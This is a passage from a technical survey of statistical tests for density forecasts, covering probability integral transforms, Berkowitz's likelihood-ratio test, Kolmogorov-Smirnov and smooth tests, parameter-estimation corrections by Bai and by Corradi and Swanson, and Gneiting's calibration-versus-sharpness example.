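If the PIT value z_t is uniform, then w_t = Φ⁻¹(z_t) is standard normal, because w_t ≤ a exactly when z_t ≤ Φ(a), which has probability Φ(a). A PIT value of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.977 becomes about 2. When the forecast is normal, the inverse normal transform returns the standardised forecast error.

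The transform loses no information. Berkowitz showed that the density of w_t equals the standard normal density multiplied by f/p, the ratio of the true density to the forecast density. This ratio is also the density of the PIT values. The normal scale helps because a few parameters describe a normal series, and its likelihood has a simple formula.

Berkowitz compared correct forecasts with an alternative in which w_t follows a first-order autoregression:

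w_t = μ + ρ(w_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t, where ε_t is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

Correct forecasts imply μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. A positive μ means the forecasts are too low on average, a σ² above 1 usually means they are too narrow, and a positive ρ means high outcomes tend to follow each other more often than the forecasts allow for.

The log-likelihood L(μ, σ², ρ) is the logarithm of the density that the autoregression gives to the observed series. To calculate it, the tester treats the first value as normal with mean μ and variance σ²/(1 − ρ²), treats each later value as normal with mean μ + ρ(w_{t−1} − μ) and variance σ², and adds up the log densities. The tester then finds the parameters that make L as large as possible, and compares that maximum with the value of L under correct forecasts:

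LR = 2 × [L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − L(0, 1, 0)]

The fit always improves somewhat, because the estimated parameters adapt to the sample. In large samples with correct forecasts, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each restriction, so the 5 percent critical value is 7.81. To test for autocorrelation alone, the tester estimates the mean and variance freely in both terms, which leaves one degree of freedom and a critical value of 3.84.

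The ten forecasts worked through earlier stand in order of PIT value, so their autocorrelation means nothing. With ρ set to zero the statistic has a closed form:

LR = n × (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

Here m is the average of the w_t and s² is their average squared deviation from m. Since all ten forecasts are normal, the w_t are the standardised errors, with m = 0.334 and s² = 0.557. The mean contributes 1.1 to the statistic and the variance 1.4, for a total of 2.5. With two restrictions, the critical value is 5.99 and the p-value is 0.28, so the test does not reject. If each error occurs ten times in a hundred forecasts, the statistic rises to 25 and the p-value falls to about three in a million. The KS test gave a p-value of about six in ten thousand for the same hundred forecasts.

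Berkowitz tried the likelihood-ratio test on simulated portfolios of stock options and compared it with value-at-risk tests, but not with the KS test. In one experiment, the risk model replaced the option-pricing formula with a straight-line approximation. With 100 outcomes, the likelihood-ratio test rejected this model in 88 percent of 1,000 simulations, while a test that counted losses beyond the 95 percent value at risk never rejected it. Adding a curvature term to the approximation reduced the likelihood-ratio test's rejection rate to 49 percent. The likelihood-ratio test also rejected the correct model too often, in 6.6 percent of simulations with 100 outcomes and 11 percent with 150, so its rejection rates slightly overstate its power.

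Large errors can be detected in much smaller samples. Frerichs and Löffler's *Evaluating credit risk models using loss density forecasts* (2003) applied the version for mean and variance to ten annual losses on a portfolio of 10,000 loans. The risk model assumed a correlation of 20 percent between borrowers' asset values, but the true correlation was 5 percent. At a nominal size of 10 percent, the test rejected this model 97 percent of the time and the correct model 12 percent of the time. The wrong correlation makes defaults cluster far too much in the forecasts. For a very large portfolio, it gives the w_t a standard deviation of about 0.46, which means that the forecast distribution is more than twice as wide as it should be.

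With an assumed correlation of 10 percent, the rejection rate was 43 percent, and adding the autocorrelation restriction lowered it to 35 percent. Testing a restriction that holds reduces power because it raises the critical value without adding to the statistic. Frerichs and Löffler therefore advised running the test both with and without the autocorrelation term.

### Simulation evidence against the KS test

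Noceti, Smith and Hodges (2003), in *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts*, compared five tests of whether PIT values are uniform, including the KS and Anderson-Darling tests. They simulated forecasts whose errors had the wrong mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis. The KS test had the lowest power of the five, and the Anderson-Darling test always did better.

Economists also revived the smooth test that Neyman had published in 1937 and that Dovern and Manner later used. Ghosh and Bera (2005), in *Smooth Test for Density Forecast Evaluation*, used four curves: a line, a parabola, a cubic and a quartic. The first two are

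π₁(z) = √12 × (z − ½)

π₂(z) = √5 × (6(z − ½)² − ½)

Under uniformity, each curve has mean 0 and variance 1, and the four are uncorrelated. For each curve, the tester adds up its values at all the PIT values, divides by √n and squares the result. The sum of the four squares is chi-squared with four degrees of freedom, with a critical value of 9.49. The line, parabola, cubic and quartic mainly pick up errors in the forecasts' mean, spread, skewness and tail weight, respectively. The forecaster can therefore see from the separate squares what to fix. Diebold and colleagues had found that the KS test lacked this guidance.

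For the ten forecasts, the four squares are 1.21, 0.43, 0.06 and 0.05. Their sum of 1.75 has a p-value of 0.78. With the errors repeated ten times, the sum is 17.5 and the p-value is 0.0016, and the squares for the mean and the spread, 12.1 and 4.3, each exceed the critical value of 3.84 for a single square. On this sample the smooth test gives weaker evidence than the KS test. Most of the error is in the mean, which produces one large gap, and the smooth test's last two curves add degrees of freedom but almost nothing to the sum.

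Ghosh and Bera estimated four models on S&P 500 returns from July 1962 to the end of 1995 and evaluated the models' forecasts for the 2,016 trading days from 1996 to 2003.

| Forecast | Smooth statistic | Spread component | Tail component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of past returns, every day | 608 | 522 | 86 |
| Normal with constant variance | 390 | 203 | 185 |
| GARCH with normal shocks | 13.4 | 12.1 | 0.06 |
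| GARCH with t shocks | 1.85 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Returns had a standard deviation of 1.25 percent in the evaluation years, against 0.86 percent in the estimation years, which explains the huge spread component in the first row. The KS test easily detected an error this large. Its statistic for the first row, multiplied by √n, was 4.89, well above the 0.1 percent critical value of 1.95. The smooth test was more useful in the last two rows. Diebold and colleagues had seen only a slight improvement in their histograms when they replaced normal shocks with t shocks, but the smooth test rejects the normal version at the 1 percent level and gives the t version a p-value of 0.76. The components do not perfectly separate the types of error, because the quartic curve also contains a squared term and so responds to errors in spread as well as in the tails.

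In *Power of the Neyman Smooth Test for Evaluating Multivariate Forecast Densities*, De Gooijer (2006) measured how often the KS test misses faults that the smooth test catches in joint forecasts of two variables. Ghosh and Bera had not measured this. In his main design, both variables are standard normal and correlated, and the forecaster gets each variable's distribution right but ignores the correlation. De Gooijer multiplied the two PIT values from each period. The product of two independent uniform numbers has the CDF x − x ln x, so he applied that CDF to the products and tested the results for uniformity. The table gives the rejection rates at the 5 percent level in 1,000 simulated samples of 100 periods, after an adjustment that gives all the tests the same size.

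| True correlation | KS test | Smooth test | Spread component alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −0.4 | 19% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 51% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 66% | 97% | 96% |

The spread component contributes most to detecting this error. When two variables move together and the forecaster treats them as unrelated, both PIT values tend to be high or low in the same period, so their product is extreme too often. When the variables move in opposite directions, their product is extreme too rarely. Both errors resemble a wrong spread, the kind of error to which the KS test is less sensitive.

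In another experiment, De Gooijer forecast each of two related series from its own past only. When the shocks to the two series had a correlation of 0.4, the KS test on the products outperformed the smooth test, rejecting 21 percent of the time compared with 14 percent.

His empirical example is also weaker evidence against the KS test than he reported. He forecast one-minute changes in the S&P 500 index and in its futures price, and tested both the ratio and the product of the two PIT values. For the ratio, the smooth test gave p-values of 0.027 with 200 forecasts and 0.004 with 300, and he concluded that the KS test did not detect a fault. But his largest gaps were 0.100 and 0.094, which have p-values of about 0.04 and 0.01 by Kolmogorov's formula, so both tests reject at the 5 percent level in both samples.

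### How many forecasts each test needs

An example with a small error shows where the difference in power comes from. Suppose the forecasts are normal with the right mean, but the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than forecast. The true CDF of the standardised error is then Φ(x/1.1), while the forecast CDF is Φ(x). The gap between them is widest where the two densities are equal, at x = ±1.05, but is only 0.023 there. With 250 forecasts, the KS band extends 0.086 on either side of the line, almost four times the gap.

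Massey's bound guarantees the KS test at least a 50 percent chance of rejection at the 5 percent level once the critical value falls to 0.023, which takes about 3,500 forecasts. The bound is pessimistic because it considers only one point of the empirical distribution function, and a real sample can also cross the band at a neighbouring point or at the other bulge. Treating the whole function as a random path with two bulges lowers the number needed to roughly 1,200 to 1,500 forecasts.

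For the likelihood-ratio test, s² approaches about 1.21 as the sample grows, so each forecast adds about 1.21 − 1 − ln 1.21 = 0.0194 to the statistic. A chi-squared test with two restrictions rejects half the time once these additions total about 5, after some 250 forecasts. Adding the autocorrelation restriction raises that number to about 300. The KS test therefore needs roughly five times as many forecasts to detect the same fault.

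| Fault | Largest gap | Forecasts that guarantee the KS test even odds | Forecasts that give the likelihood-ratio test even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation 10 percent above the forecast one | 0.023 | 3,500 | 250 |
| Mean off by a tenth of a standard deviation | 0.040 | 1,160 | 500 |

Errors in the mean cost the KS test much less, since they push the whole staircase to one side of the line.

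Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, showed that the likelihood-ratio test amounts to a test of whether the Kullback-Leibler distance between the true density f and the forecast density p is zero. This distance is the average of ln(f/p) when outcomes come from f, and it is zero only if p equals f. The statistic grows by twice this distance per forecast, provided that the w_t are normal. The distance can also be used to rank rival forecasts.

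The likelihood-ratio test is more sensitive than the KS test to the size of extreme outcomes. Outcomes 2.5 and 4 forecast standard deviations above the mean have PIT values of 0.994 and 0.99997, so replacing one with the other hardly changes the empirical distribution function used by the KS test. The likelihood uses the squares of these distances, 6.25 and 16. Most of the evidence about spread lies in the size of the largest errors, and the KS test discards it. The Anderson-Darling test keeps more of it by giving the tails extra weight, which is consistent with its better results in the simulations by Noceti and colleagues.

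The drawback of this sensitivity is that a single outcome can be enough to reject the forecasts. If 99 of 100 standardised errors have a mean of 0 and an average square of 1, and the last one is 7, the likelihood-ratio statistic for mean and variance is 9.1, above the critical value of 5.99. The same outcome moves the staircase by a single step of 0.01. Rejecting may be the right decision, because a normal forecast makes such an outcome practically impossible, but the outcome may also be a typing error in the data. If an outcome falls outside the range that a forecast allows, its PIT value is 0 or 1, w_t is infinite and the tester can't compute the statistic.

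### Faults that the likelihood-ratio test misses

The high power applies to errors in the mean, the variance and the first-order autocorrelation of the w_t. The likelihood formula takes their normality for granted. De Raaij and Raunig (2002), in *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*, described three kinds of wrong forecast that leave the mean, variance and autocorrelation as they should be:

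- The forecaster gets the mean and variance right in every period but uses a normal distribution where the true one has fat tails. The w_t are the standardised errors, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no autocorrelation.
- The forecaster issues a normal distribution with the same variance in every period, and this variance is right on average. Volatile and calm periods cancel out in the estimate of σ².
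- The forecaster issues the long-run distribution of returns every day, as banks do when they simulate losses from past price changes with equal weights. This is the forecast whose histogram Diebold and colleagues had found almost flat.

De Raaij and Raunig simulated 10,000 return series from a GARCH model with t shocks (5 degrees of freedom) and made all three kinds of forecast. They also ran the Jarque-Bera test, which compares the skewness and kurtosis of the w_t with those of a normal distribution, and an ARCH test, which checks whether large values of w_t² follow one another. The table shows rejection rates at the 5 percent level with 1,000 forecasts.

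| Forecast | Likelihood-ratio test | Jarque-Bera test | ARCH test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right variance each day, normal shape | 2% | 100% | 4% |
| Constant variance, normal shape | 3% | 100% | 44% |
| Long-run distribution every day | 3% | 0% | 58% |

The likelihood-ratio test rejected these wrong forecasts less often than it should reject correct ones. Its rejection rates were still between 2 and 4 percent with 4,000 forecasts. Berkowitz had suggested adding further lags and their squares to the autoregression, but using two lags and their squares raised the rates at 1,000 forecasts only to 3, 11 and 8 percent.

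The KS test does better here. The CDF of a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1, differs from the standard normal CDF by at most 0.038. If the variance forecasts are right, Massey's bound implies that the KS test has at least a 98 percent chance of rejecting the normal shape with 4,000 forecasts, compared with 2 percent for the likelihood-ratio test. Given enough independent outcomes, the KS test will reject any forecast whose PIT values are not uniform. It has no such advantage with the long-run distribution, because those PIT values are uniform and only their order is wrong.

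The problem with fat tails is also specific to normal forecasts, for which w_t is a rescaled forecast error. For other forecast distributions, w_t is a nonlinear function of the error, and a wrong shape will usually change the mean or variance of w_t. But banks commonly assumed normal returns, so the problem affected a large share of the forecasts that the test was meant to check.

The same pattern appeared in real data. De Raaij and Raunig evaluated 1,000 daily forecasts of S&P 500 returns from April 1998 to February 2002. One model assumed normal returns with the average variance of the previous 250 trading days. It had a p-value of 0.75 on the likelihood-ratio test, but the Jarque-Bera and ARCH tests both rejected it with p-values below 0.001. A GARCH model with normal shocks had a p-value of 0.76 on the likelihood-ratio test but also failed the Jarque-Bera test. Only GARCH with t shocks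 passed all three tests.

In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with an Application to Stock Market Returns* (2002), de Raaij and Raunig replaced the likelihood ratio with two regressions and a normality test. The first regresses w_t on its own past values, and all its coefficients should be zero. The second regresses w_t² on its own past values to detect volatility that the forecasts missed. Its constant should be 1 and its other coefficients zero. Standard errors that allow for changing variance keep the regression tests valid when the w_t are not normal. The tester must also adjust for running several tests, since three independent tests at the 5 percent level would reject correct forecasts about 14 percent of the time.

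Mitchell and Hall reported that several researchers supplemented the likelihood-ratio test with a separate normality test. In *Berkowitz Density Forecast Likelihood Ratio Test*, Ghalanos documents a function for the statistical language R that prints the Jarque-Bera statistic next to the likelihood ratio, and credits the idea to a 2004 article by Dowd in *Risk* magazine.

Another remedy keeps the likelihood ratio but drops the normal autoregression. Li and Andersson (2020), in *A likelihood ratio and Markov chain‐based method to evaluate density forecasting*, built on a test for interval forecasts that Peter Christoffersen published in 1998. Christoffersen recorded only whether each outcome fell inside its interval, and tested whether the probability of a miss was correct and did not depend on whether the previous outcome was a miss. Li and Andersson used a Markov chain, in which the probability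 of each state depends only on the state before it, to extend this idea to a whole distribution. The tester sorts the PIT values into classes and estimates the probability of moving from each class to every other. If the forecasts are correct, the probability of landing in a class equals its width, whatever the previous class was.

Such a test can detect all three of de Raaij and Raunig's faults. Fat tails put too many outcomes in the outer classes, and missed volatility makes an outcome in an outer class likely to be followed by another. In Li and Andersson's simulations, the test had very high power against both dependence and wrong distributions, and was only slightly less powerful than Berkowitz's test even when the data followed the autoregression that Berkowitz assumed.

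With k classes there are k(k − 1) free probabilities, so a test with five classes has 20 restrictions, compared with three in Berkowitz's test. Fewer classes use fewer degrees of freedom but hide faults within a class, for example when large losses are grouped with ruinous ones. A first-order chain can also miss dependence that skips a period, as when Monday's returns resemble those of the previous Monday.

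## Estimated parameters and incomplete models (2003-2006)

Kolmogorov's critical values hold for a distribution fixed in advance, but forecasters usually estimate the parameters of theirs from data. A normal forecast of returns, for example, requires estimates of the mean and variance from past returns, and a GARCH model has several more parameters. These estimates differ from the true values by chance, which changes the distribution of the KS statistic even when the model is right.

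### Testing a curve on the data that shaped it

Hubert Lilliefors studied the simplest case in *On the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Normality with Mean and Variance Unknown* (1967). The analyst fits a normal CDF using the sample mean and variance, then measures D, its largest distance from the empirical CDF. Fitting pulls the normal CDF towards the data, so D is usually smaller than it would be with the true CDF. Lilliefors found by simulation that the 5 percent critical value of √n · D is about 0.89 instead of the usual 1.36.

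For 100 observations, the critical gap is 0.136 with Kolmogorov's value and 0.089 with Lilliefors's. If the largest observed gap is 0.11, Kolmogorov's formula gives a p-value of 0.18, while the correct one is about 0.005. An analyst who uses 1.36 rejects a true normal distribution about once in 8,000 samples instead of once in 20, and also misses many distributions that are not normal. For example, the largest distance between the normal CDF and that of a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom is 0.038. The critical gap shrinks to that size at about 550 observations with Lilliefors's value, but only at about 1,280 with Kolmogorov's.

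The effect is easiest to see at the median, where the gap between the empirical CDF and the 45-degree line, multiplied by √n, has a standard deviation of 0.50 when the true parameters are used. Estimating the mean reduces it. A sample with unusually high values has too few below the true median, but its average is also high, and centring the curve on that average makes up most of the shortfall. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.25 − 1/(2π), or 0.091, and the standard deviation falls to 0.30.

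James Durbin worked out the large-sample theory of the test with estimated parameters in 1973. The statistic's limiting distribution depends on the family of distributions and on which parameters the analyst estimates, so a single table of critical values no longer works for every distribution. For an exponential distribution with an estimated mean, the 5 percent critical value is about 1.09. Tables are still possible for the normal and exponential families because the limiting distribution doesn't depend on the true parameter values, but in many time-series models it depends on those values too.

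Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test has the same problem in a more extreme form. If the analyst fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood and tests it on the same data, the transformed series always has mean 0 and variance 1, so the statistic for mean and variance is exactly zero.

### Forecasts of later data

Forecasters normally estimate a model on early data and test it on later data, to which the estimates were not fitted. The effect of estimation error on the KS test then depends on how often they re-estimate the model. Corradi and Swanson (2005), in *Predictive Density Evaluation*, give formulas for this effect under the two common schemes, building on Kenneth West's 1996 work on point forecasts. Forecasters re-estimate each period on all the data so far under the recursive scheme, and on only the latest R observations under the rolling scheme.

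The table applies their formulas to independent normal data with an estimated mean and variance. It also covers a forecaster who estimates these parameters once and keeps the estimates. R is the number of observations used for the first estimate, and P is the number of forecasts. Each entry is the standard deviation of the scaled gap at the median. Kolmogorov's critical values are based on a standard deviation of 0.50 there.

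| Estimation scheme | P = R/10 | P = R | P = 3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated once, then kept | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Recursive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rolling window | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

When the parameters are estimated only once, the same estimation error enters every forecast. If the estimated mean is too low, for example, all the PIT values are a little too high. The textbook test therefore rejects a correct model too often. When the number of forecasts, P, equals the number of observations used for estimation, R, the empirical CDF of the PIT values is about five times as likely to leave the KS band at the median as it would be without estimation error.

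Under the rolling scheme, the textbook test rejects too rarely. An unusually high outcome produces a high PIT value, then raises the estimated mean while it stays in the window, which lowers later PIT values. Under the recursive scheme, this effect exactly offsets the extra error from estimating the mean. Each forecast error is the outcome minus the average of all earlier outcomes, and for normal data these errors are independent of one another. Kolmogorov's critical values therefore remain valid in large samples, provided that the model includes all relevant history.

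All three rows approach 0.50 as P becomes small relative to R. Mazzeu, González-Rivera and colleagues (2017) state the same condition in *A Bootstrap Approach for Generalized Autocontour Testing* for a family of tests that use pairs of PIT values. Estimation error distorts the size of these tests when the evaluation sample is large relative to the estimation sample, and the distortion fades as the ratio goes to zero.

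Diebold and colleagues had relied on samples of several thousand days to make estimation error negligible. But a larger evaluation sample also makes the test sensitive to smaller errors, so the ratio of evaluation days to estimation days matters more than the sample size. Their S&P 500 study had about as many evaluation days as estimation days and estimated the parameters only once. For a normal forecast with constant variance, that ratio gives a standard deviation of 0.64 at the median, so a KS test on their PIT values would have needed a correction. Ghosh and Bera had about four times as many estimation days as evaluation days, which gives 0.54.

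### Subtracting the estimation error

Bai (2003), in *Testing Parametric Conditional Distributions of Dynamic Models*, found a way to restore a single table of critical values. He used the fact that estimation error changes the scaled gap in a known pattern. Let V(r) be the scaled gap at r with the true parameters and V̂(r) the gap with estimated ones. In large samples,

V̂(r) = V(r) + g(r)′e

Here e is the unknown estimation error multiplied by the square root of the sample size, with one entry per parameter, and g(r) contains one known curve per parameter. For a normal forecast, where x is the standard normal quantile of r, an error in the mean adds a multiple of the normal density φ(x), which peaks at the median. An error in the standard deviation adds a multiple of xφ(x), which is negative below the median and positive above it.

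The statistician Estate Khmaladze had shown in 1981 how to remove whatever follows such curves. His method is easiest to follow when there are no parameters to estimate. The scaled gap starts at 0 and must return to 0 at r = 1, because every PIT value is at or below 1. If it stands at −0.5 when r = 0.6, it has to climb 0.5 over the remaining 0.4, an average slope of 1.25. This part of the path is predictable, and Khmaladze subtracted it at every point:

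W(r) = V(r) + the integral from 0 to r of V(s)/(1 − s) ds

Only the unpredictable part of each step remains. In large samples, these parts add up to a standard Brownian motion, a random path with independent steps, each with a variance equal to the length of the interval it covers.

With estimated parameters, the analyst has more to predict. At each point s, she takes the rest of the path, from s to 1, and regresses its steps on a constant and on the slopes of the curves in g. For the normal forecast, the regressors are 1, −x and 1 − x². The fitted value at s predicts the next step, and she subtracts it. If h(s) is the vector of regressors, Bai's transformed gap is

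Ŵ(r) = V̂(r) − the integral from 0 to r of h(s)′ C(s)⁻¹ [ the integral from s to 1 of h(τ) dV̂(τ) ] ds

where C(s) is the integral of h(τ)h(τ)′ from s to 1. The inner integral and C(s) are the two ingredients of any least-squares regression. Estimation error adds to each step a combination of the same slopes, so the regression fits it perfectly and the subtraction removes it, whatever e happens to be. The result has the same Brownian limit for every model. The test statistic is the largest absolute value of Ŵ, and its 5 percent critical value is 2.24.

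Bai proved this for a wide range of models, including autoregressions and GARCH, and used the test to check normal and t distributions in a GARCH model of New York Stock Exchange returns. The data need not be stationary. Corradi and Swanson showed in *Predictive Density Evaluation* that the limit also holds for recursive and rolling forecasts, as long as the ratio of the evaluation sample's size to the estimation sample's size stays bounded.

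The analyst has to derive h for each model, and the integral can be hard to compute. Like the KS test, Bai's test can miss dependence. Corradi and Swanson point out that when PIT values are uniform but dependent, Bai's statistic is not guaranteed to grow with the sample size. Its critical values are also invalid in that case, because Bai assumed that the model uses all the relevant past, which the data cannot generally confirm.

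### Models that leave out some of the past

Corradi and Swanson dropped the assumption of correct dynamic specification in *Bootstrap Conditional Distribution Tests In the Presence of Dynamic Misspecification*, a 2001 working paper that appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2006. They call a model dynamically misspecified if it omits past information that would change the distribution of the next outcome. Such a model may still give the right distribution for the information it does use.

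Suppose each value of a series is 0.2 times the sum of the previous two values, plus a standard normal shock. A forecaster uses only the latest value. Given that value alone, the next one is still exactly normal, with a mean of 0.25 times the latest value and a standard deviation of 1.02. If she issues that distribution, her PIT values are uniform but not independent, because her errors contain the effect of the omitted value. The correlation between errors two periods apart is 0.19.

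This dependence raises the standard deviation of the scaled gap at the median from 0.50 to about 0.57, which nearly triples the chance that the gap falls outside the KS band there. Forecasts made several steps ahead have the same problem because their errors overlap.

Corradi and Swanson's null hypothesis is that some parameter value θ₀ exists for which

Pr(y_t ≤ y, given X_t) = F(y, given X_t; θ₀) for every y

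where X_t is the information that the forecaster chose to use and F is the model's CDF. Under the null, the maximum likelihood estimates converge to θ₀. The hypothesis therefore concerns the density at the values to which the estimates converge, which in the example are 0.25 and 1.02. It doesn't concern the densities that the forecaster issued with estimates from a finite sample, which are the subject of a later group of tests.

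This null suits a forecaster who wants to know whether the shape of her distribution is right given a short list of variables. A test that also requires independent PIT values would reject her model and might lead her to give up the normal distribution even though it is correct. She also avoids a preliminary test to choose the number of past values, which would distort the size of the main test. However, Corradi and Swanson have to assume that the series is stationary.

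### Critical values from blocks of data

Their statistic is the ordinary KS statistic, calculated with estimated parameters and multiplied by √T, where T is the number of observations. Its limiting distribution depends on the dependence among the PIT values, the estimation error, and the relation between the two. All three vary from one data set to the next, so no table can list the critical values.

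The usual solution would be to simulate many series from the fitted model and see how large the statistic gets. That fails here because a simulated series contains only the dependence that the model knows about. In the example, the simulated PIT values would be independent and the critical value too small. Corradi and Swanson instead resample the data in blocks, which preserve whatever dependence the series has:

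1. Estimate the model, calculate the PIT values and find the statistic, the largest value of √T · |G(r) − r|, where G(r) is the share of PIT values at or below r.
2. Pair each outcome with the past values that the model uses to forecast it. Draw blocks of l consecutive pairs at random, with replacement, and join them until the new series has T pairs.
3. Re-estimate the model on the new series and calculate its PIT values with the new estimates. Let G*(r) be the share of these at or below r.
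4. Find the largest value of √T · |G*(r) − G(r)|.
5. Repeat the last three steps many times. Reject the model at the 5 percent level if the statistic from the first step exceeds 95 percent of the resampled ones.

The recentring term is the G(r) that replaces r in the fourth step. Each new series is drawn from the observed data, so the staircase of its PIT values varies around the staircase of the observed data, not around the 45-degree line. If the model is wrong, the original staircase lies far from the line, and measuring the resampled gaps from the line would raise the critical value along with the statistic, leaving the test with little power. Gaps measured from G(r) reflect only sampling variation, which includes estimation error because the parameters are re-estimated on each new series.

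Corradi and Swanson tried the test on simulated series. The forecast was always a normal distribution whose mean was an estimated multiple of the previous value, with no constant. The variance was also estimated. The table shows rejection rates at the 5 percent level in 500 simulations, each with 100 resamples using blocks of 40.

| How the data arose | 500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
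| One past value, normal shocks | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Two past values, normal shocks | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Two past values, t shocks with 5 degrees of freedom | 28.0% | 57.6% |
| Two past values, t shocks with 3 degrees of freedom | 80.6% | 99.8% |
| Slope higher by 0.2 after positive values | 32.0% | 59.4% |
| Slope higher by 0.4 after positive values | 90.2% | 99.8% |

The null hypothesis is true in the first two rows, and omitting the second value hardly changes the rejection rate. With blocks of 25, 40 and 50, the rates in those rows ranged from 3.4 to 7.0 percent. Chance could explain most of that range, since rates estimated from 500 simulations have a standard error of about one percentage point.

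The power against t shocks with 5 degrees of freedom is modest, as expected for such a small gap between the two CDFs. The last two rows probably overstate the test's power. A higher slope after positive values raises the average of the series above zero, and a model without a constant can't match that average. So part of what the test detected was an error in the mean that most forecasters would have removed by adding a constant.

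PIT values can also be uniform when the forecast is not the correct distribution given the information it uses, as when a forecaster issues the long-run distribution every day. Corradi and Swanson therefore included a second statistic that extends a test Donald Andrews published in 1997 for independent data. It compares the share of periods in which the outcome is at or below u and the past value is at or below v with the share the model implies, and takes the largest gap over all u and v. A fault that averages out over all periods can still show up among the periods with low past values. In the simulations, this statistic rejected correct models slightly too often, in 5.8 to 9.0 percent of runs, and had about the same power as the PIT version.

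### Recursive forecasts and US inflation

The steps above test a model on the data used to estimate it. Recursive and rolling forecasts need a further correction, which Corradi and Swanson (2004) explain in *Predictive Density and Conditional Confidence Interval Accuracy Tests*. Recursive forecasting uses the early observations in every estimate and the late ones in only a few, while rolling forecasting uses the middle observations most often. Block resampling gives every part of the sample about the same chance of appearing at any position, so the resampled estimates are biased, in a direction that varies from sample to sample. This bias is negligible when the model is estimated once on the whole sample, but with recursive or rolling forecasts it is as large as the estimation error.

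To correct this, they change the function that the resampled estimates maximise, subtracting a term that makes its average slope zero at the original estimate. The resampled estimates then scatter around that value. They also subtract the full-sample average from each resampled share of PIT values. This second adjustment is necessary even when the evaluation sample is small enough for estimation error to be ignored, because the resampled evaluation periods come from the whole data set.

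An earlier version, *Predictive Density Accuracy Tests* (Corradi and Swanson, 2004), corrected the bias with extra terms in the bootstrap statistic. In simulations with 800 and 1,600 observations, the correction generally improved the coverage of confidence intervals for autoregression parameters, which was poor without it. Coverage was worse for more persistent series, especially with short blocks. Omitting a relevant past value made little difference.

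The same paper applies the method to US consumer price inflation from 1954 to 2003. Corradi and Swanson used the first 300 months for the initial estimates and made one-month-ahead forecasts for the other 300, re-estimating the models each month on all the data so far. They compared models that used past inflation with models that added unemployment, each with both a normal and a t distribution. Because they had as many forecasts as initial observations, they could not assume that estimation error was negligible.

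Corradi and Swanson regarded all of these models as approximations, so they tested whether any came closer to the true CDF than the one they chose as a benchmark, rather than whether any was correct. The comparison works even though the true CDF is never observed. For a given inflation rate u, they took the forecast probability that inflation would be at or below u, subtracted 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and squared the result. On average, this square equals the squared distance between the forecast probability and the true one, plus an amount that is the same for every model, so the model with the lower average is closer to the truth. They averaged over 100 evenly spaced values of u and took critical values from 100 resamples.

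### What the repairs cost

Bai's test uses one critical value for all models but requires new algebra for each. The block bootstrap needs no algebra, but the analyst has to re-estimate the model for every resample and choose a block length. Short blocks break up the dependence the method is meant to preserve, and long ones leave few blocks to draw from. Corradi and Swanson doubted that existing rules for choosing the length would work for their statistic, so they reported results for three lengths. They also mentioned the shortcut of evaluating so few forecasts that estimation error becomes negligible, but advised against it because it reduces power and they had no rule for how many to use.

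Kheifets (2014), in *Specification Tests for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, preferred to simulate from the fitted model, which requires no block length. In his application to stock index returns, simulating a series took 0.0164 seconds and estimating a model took about 50 times as long. At that speed, a test with 1,000 resamples takes about 14 minutes, almost all of it for estimation, so drawing blocks instead of simulating saves almost no time. Perera and Silvapulle (2023), in *Bootstrap specification tests for dynamic conditional distribution models*, also simulated from the fitted model and proved that the method is valid for autoregressions with GARCH-type errors. These tests have a stricter null hypothesis than Corradi and Swanson's because they require the model to include all the relevant past information.

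Fourteen minutes is a short time for testing one model, but a forecaster who compares dozens of models at several horizons has to repeat the computation for each model and horizon, and can't look up any of the critical values. Malte Knüppel, a Bundesbank economist who later proposed simpler tests, wrote that forecasters hardly used Corradi and Swanson's tests because the critical values depend on the data and the computation is heavy.

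## What uniform PIT values do not show: sharpness and ranking (2007-2022)

Even with the right critical values, a KS test can pass a poor forecast, such as one that gives the long-run distribution of returns every day. Gneiting and colleagues constructed an example in which several forecasters have uniform PIT values but only one uses all the available information.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

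In each period, a mean μ is drawn from N(0,1) and then an outcome from N(μ,1), where the second number is the variance. The mean represents the current state of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster observes μ and issues N(μ,1). The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues N(0,2), the long-run distribution of the outcomes. Its variance is the sum of the variance of μ and the variance of the outcomes around μ.

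The ideal forecaster's PIT value is Φ(y − μ), which is uniform because y − μ is standard normal. The climatological forecaster's PIT value is Φ(y/√2), which is also uniform because y/√2 is standard normal over all periods. But when μ is 2, the climatological forecast puts half of its probability below 0, where only 2 percent of outcomes fall.

Gneiting and colleagues added an unfocused forecaster, who knows μ but tosses a coin to set τ to 1 or −1 and forecasts an equal mixture of N(μ,1) and N(μ + τ,1). When τ is 1, his median is half a unit too high, and 69 percent of outcomes fall below it. When τ is −1, his median is half a unit too low, and 31 percent fall below it. The average is exactly 50 percent, and the errors cancel in the same way at every other percentile.

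A fourth forecaster, adapted from a 2001 example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, issues N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69) with equal probability. His PIT values are not quite uniform, but their CDF stays within 0.0032 of the 45-degree line. The KS band is wider than that for samples of fewer than about 180,000 forecasts.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 periods. The log score in the table is the logarithm of the forecast density at the realised value, so a higher score is better.

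| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 |

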